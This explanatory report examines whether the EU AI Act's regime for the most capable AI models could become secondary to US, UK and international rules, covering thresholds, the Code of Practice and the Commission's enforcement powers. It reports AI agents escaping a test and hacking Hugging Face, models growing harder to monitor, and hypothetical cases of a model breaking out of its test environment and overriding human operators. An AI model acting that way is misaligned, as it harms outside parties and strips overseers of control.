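# Will the EU AI Act Be Overtaken by Rules Made Elsewhere for the Most Capable AI Systems?

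## What would it mean for the EU AI Act to become subsidiary?

The EU AI Act (the Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, agreed in 2024. It binds companies directly in every member state, and those that break it can face heavy fines. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission calls it the first-ever legal framework on AI. The Act has been taking effect in stages since 2025, and the law firm Slaughter and May notes that some obligations start as late as 2030.

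Most of the Act regulates AI according to its use, so software that screens job applicants faces strict rules and a spam filter doesn't. The Commission proposed this scheme in April 2021, but it didn't suit general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks and which other companies can build into thousands of products. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) recounts how lawmakers fixed this. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit where Risto Uuk heads European policy, pointed out the problem in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. National governments worked on it through 2022, the European Parliament put forward a tiered regime in June 2023, and negotiators merged the two positions that December. Uuk helped shape these provisions, so he has a stake in their reputation.

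The Act now directly regulates providers of general-purpose models, with a stricter tier for the most capable ones, the "models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers in the tier must, among other things, test their models and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, has had real enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU passed the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reported in May that Brussels kept its framework for the most powerful models when it agreed to the delay.

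Companies that train models of this size also deal with governments outside the EU. The AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* lists several of the regulatory regimes side by side.

- The US federal government tests models under agreements with developers, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in June 2026 it ordered the American developer Anthropic to block non-Americans from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
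- US states pass their own laws for frontier developers, the companies at or near the highest current capability; California's SB 53 is one.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models by agreement with the companies that make them.
- Groups of states have begun to act together: in September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

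### Subsidiary in law, in operation, in content

"Subsidiary" here means secondary to rules, tests or decisions that people outside the EU make. This differs from subsidiarity, the constitutional principle that the EU should act (outside the areas reserved to it) only where member states can't achieve the goal well enough by themselves. Subsidiarity concerns, for example, whether the AI Office or a national regulator in Dublin should supervise a model provider. The EU treaties don't address whether the Act is subsidiary in the sense used here, which concerns questions such as whether the AI Office or a laboratory in London examines a model first.

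The Act could become subsidiary in three senses, and they come apart more easily than one might expect.

The Act would be subsidiary in law if its own text, or a treaty that binds the EU, gave outside rules priority. Suppose that in 2029 the EU joins a treaty that creates an inspectorate in Geneva. The treaty makes a Geneva certificate full proof that a model meets the Act's testing duties, and the Commission may not ask for anything more. This kind of change would be hard to miss, because it would require amending the Act or ratifying the treaty, and parliaments would vote on it.

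But the Geneva treaty might change very little in practice. If the inspectorate spent its first three years arguing about its budget and certified nothing, the AI Office would go on questioning companies as before. If the inspectorate opened on time and adopted the EU's Code of Practice as its manual, Geneva would make the final decisions, but it would be applying European standards.

The Act would be subsidiary in practice if other bodies saw, tested, delayed or stopped models before the AI Office did. For example, a developer might give UK AISI a new model eight weeks before launch, and the testers might find that it can break into hospital networks. The developer would then postpone the launch, retrain the model, and send the AI Office its paperwork only when the product went on sale. The Act's text would be unchanged, and the Commission could still demand documents and impose a fine,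 but every decision that changed the model would have been made before the Commission had anything to review.

Something close to this has already happened once. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report published by The New Indian Express in October 2026. An unnamed EU official conceded in the report that the problem could recur. This case involved one model and one set of orders, so it shows that the AI Office can have to wait behind others to test a model, but not how often that will happen.

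The Act would be subsidiary in content if Europe enforced standards that others had written. Suppose the AI Office needs to measure whether a model helps people make chemical weapons, and it adopts a CAISI protocol unchanged. A company skips the test and the Commission fines it. The demand, the fine and the appeal would all happen inside the EU, under EU law, and the AI Office may well have been the first to see the model, but an American agency would have written the test.

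This is the hardest of the three to judge, because regulators often borrow technical standards without being seen as weaker for it. One can tell borrowing from dependence by who has to act before a company's duties change. Europe would be dependent if a revision to CAISI's protocol changed European duties the same day, but only borrowing if the AI Office first had to read the revision and decide whether to adopt it. The Act allows either, because its drafters deliberately kept the detail out of the law. Uuk describes the Code as a stand-in until harmonised standards exist, and as a way to update expectations without reopening the law. The AI Office convened the Code's drafting and nearly a thousand stakeholders took part, so for now the detailed text comes from a process that Europe organised itself.

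Losing influence abroad is also a separate matter. The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules to other countries because companies apply them worldwide or governments copy them. The Act could have no such effect and still govern every model on sale in Europe.

### Four tests

To find out whether the Act is subsidiary in any of these senses, one can put four questions to the evidence.

1. Who can compel a developer? Only legal force counts here. A company can decline to work with UK AISI, since the arrangement rests on agreement. It can't safely decline a request from the Commission, which may fine providers up to 3% of their global annual turnover.
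2. Who sees a model first? This means working access to the model itself, and the answer is a date: so many weeks before release, or after it.
3. Who can stop a release? A power on paper and a power that somebody has used are different things, and so are keeping a model off the market and withdrawing it later.
4. Whose text sets the substance? The place to look is the document that a company's safety engineers open when they plan their tests, and then at who has the right to amend it.

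The Commission can order a provider to take a model off the EU market, but that order would apply only within the EU. The American order of June 2026 reached further, shutting out non-Americans in general. Judith Dada's *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* calls it the first time that a government forced the withdrawal of a publicly released frontier model.

There is also a dispute about how early the Commission's powers begin. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and pre-market testing generally fall outside the Act, according to the summary of his *Pacing Frontier AI Models*. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. If Huijts is right, the Commission can withdraw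 a model and punish its maker but will struggle to prevent a release, leaving that to the developer or to a government with other means of stopping it.

The first question bears mostly on law, the second on operation and the fourth on content, while the one about stopping a release bears on both law and operation. The answers can differ. If the Commission could compel every developer in the world but saw every model last, it would be supreme in law and secondary in operation. A company's lawyers would then say that the Act is the regime that matters most, while its safety team would name UK AISI or CAISI, and both would be right about their own work.

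### Who thinks what

The Commission regards the Act as a durable base. Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's tech chief, praised the Act at a conference as a strong regulatory basis, according to a POLITICO report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). She argues that the US is reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). She also predicts that countries which now refuse to regulate AI will soon change their minds, as quoted by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Uuk broadly agrees with the Commission, though he says the real test of the law is whether the Commission uses its new powers.

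Others accept the Act's text but criticise its enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, says enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, credits it with anticipating AI agents that go rogue but says the AI Office has far too few staff. He and three other lawmakers also see gaps in the law itself, especially on who pays when a model causes harm.

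The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three non-profits that work on AI policy, want an international body alongside the Act. Their open letter to EU leaders, also signed by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asks the EU to back the Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists full enforcement of the Act first among the letter's demands, so the signatories plainly don't intend the board to replace it.

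Others focus more on access than on rules. Dada wants Europe to join other middle powers in bargaining for guaranteed access to American models. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) responds to the cut-off by calling for more European digital autonomy. On this view, a regulator's powers over a model are of little use if another government can decide whether Europeans get it.

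Several of these opinions are compatible because they answer different questions. Voss is talking about operation and Virkkunen mainly about law, and the French council could agree with both.

*Risk without borders*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, comes closest to predicting outright that other rules will displace the Act. The paper argues that unless the Act covers the most critical risks, it will have no global influence and "will be superseded by alternative frameworks that better address known AI risks". It checks the Act against nine kinds of malicious use, from bioweapons to fraud, and finds extensive coverage of only one, state surveillance.

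The prediction is conditional, and it dates from before the Digital Omnibus became law. It concerns the Act as a model for foreign governments, so "superseded" means that they would copy something else. That would be a defeat for the Brussels effect, but companies selling in Europe would still have to obey the Act. The effect on the Act's standing within the EU would be indirect. If better frameworks develop elsewhere, the AI Office will have good reason to borrow from them, and the Act could gradually become subsidiary in content without anyone having voted for that. The Elcano paper advises Brussels to stop presenting the Act as a ready-made blueprint and to use the law's periodic reviews to fill the gaps.

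## What does the Act require of the most capable models, and what does it miss?

The Elcano paper argues that the Act leaves serious risks uncovered. How fair that criticism is depends on which models the Act covers and when in a model's life it applies. A few definitions that lawmakers agreed on in 2023 determine both.

### How a model enters the top tier

A model has to meet two conditions. It must be general-purpose, and it must have "high-impact capabilities".

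Under Article 3(63), a model counts as general-purpose only if it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces this definition from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Act doesn't define "significant generality", so the Commission supplied a working test in guidelines of July 2025. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the test is whether training took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations and the model can produce language, or images or video from text. A model below that figure may still qualify, and one above it may not, depending on how general it is.

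Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so a model at the frontier today may not be there in three years, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that the models in this tier will change over time. To make the standard usable, Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines. The drafters meant that number as a starting point. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces their explanation that it should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and that tests of capability should supplement it. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still shows 10^25.

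According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission may reject the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), which include the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the kinds of input and output. A company that objects to a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it up to date.

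A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition, or once it becomes known that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that notice is due this early because developers book computing capacity long before a training run begins. The AI Office should therefore learn that a very large model is coming months before there is anything to test, but notification does not give it access to the model.

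### A late addition

The Commission's original draft had no stricter tier for the most capable models. National governments adopted their position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. In Uuk's account, however, work on general-purpose models began well before then. Both can be true, since the governments clearly didn't write their provisions in six days, but the stricter tier took shape during 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular.

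According to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the general-purpose rules nearly derailed the whole law because opponents feared for European developers such as the French company Mistral. The rules that survived are short, and Article 55, the core of the tier for the most capable models, imposes only four duties.

### The duties in the Act itself

Every provider of a general-purpose model has the duties in Article 53, whether or not its model is in the top tier. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces them. The provider must:

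- keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the AI Office to request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model has systemic risk. Companies outside the EU may also have to appoint a representative inside it.

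Article 55 adds four duties for the top tier. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* includes the definition of systemic risk from Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, be able to spread at scale, and significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

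Article 55 doesn't set a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, or require an outsider to test the model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that a provider must evaluate the model before first placing it on the market, but can use its own staff or independent testers. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in such details. A provider that doesn't follow an approved code has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

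### The Code, followed through one release

The Code of Practice has three chapters, and according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, only the Safety and Security chapter concerns Article 55. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead its drafting, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs. The chapter contains ten commitments (European Commission, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

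Suppose Larkfield, an invented Californian company, has signed the Code. On 1 March 2027 it books computing capacity to train its largest model yet, Tern, with 3 × 10^26 operations, thirty times the threshold. It now knows that Tern will be in the top tier, so it has until 15 March to notify the Commission, and it does so on the last day.

Larkfield must next write a Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for managing systemic risk. It is due four weeks after the notification, on 12 April, and in any case no later than two weeks before release. The AI Office must get an unredacted copy within five business days. The central part is a set of risk tiers, which Larkfield defines itself. For biological weapons, for example, a model might be in tier 1 if it helps no more than a textbook, tier 2 if it saves a trained biologist weeks of work, and tier 3 if it can guide a novice. The tiers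 must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Larkfield must also estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far, and describe the safeguards each tier requires.

The company must also disclose in its Framework whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model, and by what process. The Code doesn't limit this to European governments, so if Larkfield gives an American agency a say over its releases, it must tell the AI Office.

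While training runs from April to July, Larkfield carries out lighter, often automated tests at trigger points it has chosen and justified, such as every doubling of the computing used. The full assessment has to happen before release, so Larkfield does it in August.

Larkfield first compiles a list of risks from the types in the Code's first appendix and adds the specified risks that every signatory must examine, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It takes into account information from the AI Office, the scientific panel and any other initiative, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. It then writes scenarios for each risk.

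The analysis that follows combines background research with tests of the model. Acceptable methods include question sets, attacks by expert testers and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model. Some tests must be open-ended, because a fixed test only finds problems its designers thought of. Larkfield then estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The Code lets it write "moderate" or give a percentage and a sum in euros, so two companies can describe the same danger in ways that can't be compared.

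Larkfield then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin, as it must, for what its tests may have missed. Suppose Tern is in tier 2 for biology, and testers get past its refusals in an afternoon. Larkfield judges the risk unacceptable. Under Measure 4.2 it can't proceed until it has fixed the problem, so it filters Tern's answers, trains it to refuse more robustly and plans to open the biology functions only to vetted laboratories. It then repeats the process, starting with risk identification, and in September finds the risk acceptable.

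Larkfield also has to meet security requirements. It has to name the attackers it means to withstand, including any among its own staff, and protect Tern until it deletes the model or publishes the parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Code exempts a model from these requirements if it is weaker than one whose parameters anybody can already download.

Before releasing Tern on 20 September, Larkfield writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the most demanding document in the chapter. In it, Larkfield justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and describes the conditions under which they would no longer be. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see what the model did. Larkfield must also describe its plans for developing Tern over the following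 six months and any role Tern has in building or checking other models. It must include any available reports from outside evaluators who tested Tern before release, as far as confidentiality allows.

Larkfield doesn't have to wait for the AI Office's permission at any step in this process. The company writes the tiers, runs most of the tests and makes the decision, and the AI Office can question the reasoning. This is very different from how the EU approves medicines, and it's the main reason the date when someone outside the company can examine the model matters so much.

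After release, the Code requires Larkfield to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to Tern's most capable version, any written reasoning steps it produces, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Larkfield may not train on their tests or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can't normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. A company is exempt from providing this access if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that meets the Code's criteria.

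On 4 November a grid operator's network fails after an agent running on Tern issues the wrong commands. Companies have two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They can have up to 15 days for less severe incidents, according to the institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), and must send an update every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. If Larkfield resolves this one on 15 December, its final report is due by 13 February 2028. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* stresses that the duty begins before anything goes wrong, since a company that keeps no records can't reconstruct the causes later. Larkfield must keep its incident reports for at least five years and its safety records for ten.

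Even if Larkfield does all this, it has no guarantee of being found compliant. According to the Code's preamble, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Following a harmonised standard, once one exists, would create a legal presumption that the company complies.

### What the Omnibus left alone

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 barely changed these rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the high-risk rules were delayed because technical standards for those systems were late and national authorities weren't ready. Neither problem has much to do with the model tier, where the Code stands in for standards and the Commission supervises.

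The law firm Steptoe confirms that the Omnibus does not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The Commission marks new and amended passages in its online edition of the Act, and Articles 51 and 52 have no such marks.

One change does affect companies such as Larkfield, because the AI Office now has exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If Larkfield sells a chat assistant that runs on Tern, the AI Office supervises the assistant as well as the model. The Omnibus also permits model providers to process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Under an older grace period, models that companies released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply,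 as the Future of Life Institute notes, so some of the models on sale today aren't yet subject to the full regime.

### Models that stay inside the company

Several AI incidents in 2026 happened while developers were still training or testing a model, the period Huijts and the Commission disagree about.

The narrow reading starts from Article 2, which applies the rules for models to providers that place them on the EU market. Article 3 defines this as first supplying a model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity. AI systems have a second trigger, "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use, but lawmakers didn't extend it to models. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before release, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for those purposes from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. *Top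 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Huijts largely agrees. On this reading, Larkfield owed the Commission a notification in March but had no Article 55 duties towards Tern until September.

Several parts of the text also support the broad reading. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks that stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. The notification deadline can pass before training starts, which would be odd if nothing before release counted. *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, makes an exception for a company that uses its own model in purely internal processes, provided that these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it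 adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which the European Commission's 2024 Q&A takes to mean that the exception doesn't cover them. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a company can place a model on the market without selling it, by using it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

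Recital 97 excludes models that a company uses, before release, for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. That phrase narrows the dispute considerably because it distinguishes a model that is only being tested from one already used for other work.

Suppose that in August Tern breaks out of Larkfield's test environment and gets into a stranger's server. Larkfield was only testing it, so the text seems to favor the narrow reading. The best support for the Commission's contrary view may be the last sentence of Article 2(8), which keeps "testing in real world conditions" under the Act. But Article 3(57) defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, to gather reliable data. That describes a planned trial, so an escape fits the definition poorly.

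Suppose instead that Larkfield keeps Tern off the market for six months and uses it to write the software behind a service Larkfield sells in Germany. The broad reading is stronger here, since paying customers depend on the model's work. In a third, intermediate case, Tern is already on sale and Larkfield continues to train it. The word "development" in Article 55 plausibly covers that training, though Larkfield might reply that the result is a new model it hasn't yet released.

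The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) is a further obstacle because it requires actual harm: death or serious injury, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If Larkfield's engineers shut Tern down within an hour and it has copied no personal data, the break-in may not qualify, even on the broad reading. The Code does treat near misses as a possible reason for a company to reassess its Framework.

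The Code generally applies earlier in a model's life than the Act, whose language is about markets. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model's "development", "use" or release only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must take models under development into account in their Frameworks, and the security commitment covers a model's whole life. But the two heaviest duties, the full assessment and the Model Report, are still due only before a model goes on the market. A company that never released its best model could therefore use it internally for a year with only the lighter tests, unless these found something worrying. Companies that haven't signed the Code have made none of these commitments.

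Until a court rules, Larkfield could reasonably plan on the narrow reading for tests and on the broad one for everything else.

### Science and defence

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university's climate model qualifies, but a commercial model that scientists use doesn't.

Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems" that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whereas the research exclusions name both systems and models. Read literally, it doesn't cover general-purpose models at all. This makes sense for a model that also has civilian customers, because Larkfield should still owe Tern its duties when a defence ministry buys a licence. The position is less clear for a model that a company builds only for an army. A defence ministry could then invoke the first sentence of Article 2(3), which leaves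 the member states' national security powers untouched.

The Act also lacks a general definition of an AI model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found the boundary between "model" and "system" inconsistent nearly everywhere. They propose treating the trained parameters and architecture as the model, and calling it a system once someone adds an interface and other components. Under that definition, the ministry's chat program would be exempt, but the parameters inside it might not be.

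### Dangerous models that aren't general-purpose

Slaughter and May's lawyers doubt that the tier catches the right models. They think the 10^25 threshold may prove too wide, because more and more models will pass it and overwhelm the Commission. But it may also be too narrow, because a small "student" model can gain many of a large "teacher" model's abilities through distillation (training on the teacher's output). Under the guidelines, the teacher's training compute doesn't count towards the student's total. The Commission can still close this gap by designating such a student individually, if it notices in time.

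The Act's systemic-risk rules are harder to apply to a specialised model, because only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk in the legal sense. The lawyers mention models that find security holes in critical software and models for biological research. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine one biological model in detail in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*.

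ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. The user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, while the two larger ones are offered through an online service with safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues examined where ESM3 might help in a standard seven-step chain from the intention to carry out a biological attack to the release of the agent. They judged that it could make four steps easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They based this on the model's documentation, not laboratory measurements, and they acknowledge that other researchers consider such tools unlikely to add much to the real risk.

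Their legal argument doesn't depend on the exact size of the danger. They put ESM3's training at about 10^24 operations, well above the 10^23 in the Commission's test for general-purpose models and about a tenth of the 10^25 that would put it in the top tier automatically. But ESM3 produces proteins, and the test requires language. The Commission argues in its guidelines that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives it such a wide range of abilities. It also lists models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside the general-purpose category.

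Other parts of the Act support including biological models. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general, and ESM3 fits that description. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the inputs and outputs that the Commission should consider when it designates a model. Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk. The drafters evidently had biology in mind, yet the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) may exclude a biological model before anyone assesses how dangerous it is.

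Whether ESM3 counts as a general-purpose model under the Act depends on whether many different tasks within one science amount to "a wide range of distinct tasks". ESM3 can generate new protein sequences, predict structures and annotate functions, among other things, usually with little retraining. A biologist would call these tasks distinct, but someone comparing ESM3 with a chatbot probably wouldn't. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, and that the same may be true of other well-known biological models such as AlphaFold.

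The paper suggests several remedies. The quickest is for the Commission to read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b). That would contradict the Commission's own guidelines, so the paper recommends revising those too, which the Commission can do alone because they aren't binding. A company could challenge the designation before the EU's Court of Justice, which alone can interpret the Act with authority. The EU could also add biological models to its export control list for dual-use goods, although that wouldn't stop anyone inside the Union from misusing them. The most robust remedy would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. That would require Parliament and the national governments to reopen a law they finished amending in July.

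## Can the European Commission enforce those requirements?

The Commission has had the legal power to enforce the requirements since 2 August 2026. Its powers range from requesting documents by letter to ordering a model off the EU market. By early December it had sent letters but had not announced any stronger measures. It plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or possibly January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

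### From a letter to a fine

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. For the first year, the Commission couldn't investigate providers, order them to change anything or fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It now has four powers, each in its own article of the Act.

1. Requests for information (Article 91). The AI Office can demand the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to check compliance. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
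2. Evaluation (Article 92). If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can test the model itself.
3. Measures (Article 93). The Commission can require corrective steps. In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
4. Fines (Article 101). The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, and also for ignoring a request, answering it misleadingly or obstructing an evaluation.

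The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The €15 million limit applies to developers with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €200 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, and a developer with €40 billion up to €1.2 billion. For comparison, the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under the Digital Markets Act.

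Suppose that in February 2028 the AI Office reads Larkfield's final report on how its model Tern brought down a grid operator's network, and doesn't believe it. In March it requests the logs, along with every test of how Tern behaves when it controls industrial equipment. Larkfield sends a twelve-page summary and no logs. The Commission could now fine Larkfield for an incomplete answer, but the AI Office instead tests Tern in a simulated control room, where the model overrides the human operator in 9 runs out of 100. The Commission then tells Larkfield to stop Tern from sending commands to critical infrastructure in the EU. If Larkfield refuses, it can be fined and lose the European market. It could challenge these decisions in the EU's courts, and keep selling Tern in Texas throughout.

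Evaluating a model is the hard part of enforcement, and the Commission sometimes has to do it. Under Article 93, it can demand that a provider mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Much of the Act's force therefore depends on whether the AI Office can test a frontier model competently.

There is also some confusion about whether providers must answer a request for information, the first step. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, companies don't have to answer a simple request, though they can be fined for a misleading answer. The briefing on Mondaq describes the same arrangement for the AI systems that the AI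 Office supervises. For models, however, it lists ignoring a request among the things that can lead to a fine, so a provider that ignored one because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

### What the Commission has asked so far

Accounts differ on when the Commission sent the first requests. Mätzler gives 24 August, and the Mondaq briefing gives 29 August, a Saturday. The earlier date fits the press coverage much better. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the requests on 26 August, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Virkkunen confirmed that week that the Commission had used its new powers. Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to an AFP story in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame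 des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, and the later date probably comes from that post.

On safety and security, the requests covered how companies protect their models, whether they let independent outsiders evaluate them, and how they monitor a model once it is on sale. They also covered copyright, including the summaries of training content.

Sources also differ on how many companies received requests. Borak counted more than 30 in the US, Europe and Asia. The Mondaq briefing applies that figure to the copyright requests alone, which went to companies that hadn't published a detailed summary and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. But Virkkunen told TVN24 that about 10 companies with the most advanced models got the safety questions and about 20 got the copyright ones. The figure of more than 30 therefore most likely covers both groups, and only about 20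 companies had to answer questions about their training data.

Virkkunen also told TVN24 that the Commission had sent companies guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. She has since described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act, in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 doesn't go that far, and the commitments on outside evaluators are in the voluntary Code. The AI Office seems to be using its first formal letters to move a practice in the Code towards being a requirement for all the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code and would have little ground for complaint, but Meta hasn't and could reasonably ask where the law requires this.

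Some leading developers got no letter in August. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). It is unclear from public accounts whether OpenAI and Anthropic were in that first batch, but both had received formal questions by the autumn. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) adds, from the same Euronews report, that both had volunteered documents and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

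The Commission sent the two companies a follow-up on 6 November. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had happened in Europe. According to Uuk's summary of Henning's report for Rapporteur, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

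OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission's requests on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek that otherwise mostly retells Bloomberg. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So by then it had not imposed a compulsory evaluation, an order or a fine on either company, and it hasn't announced one against anyone else. The EU did eventually test Anthropic's Mythos, presumably with the company's agreement.

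### The test case: Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Several bodies with very different powers then looked into the breach, so it gives a rough idea of how the Commission's powers compare with those of the others.

OpenAI had the most control and acted first. On 20 July it concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). By 18 August it had also paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

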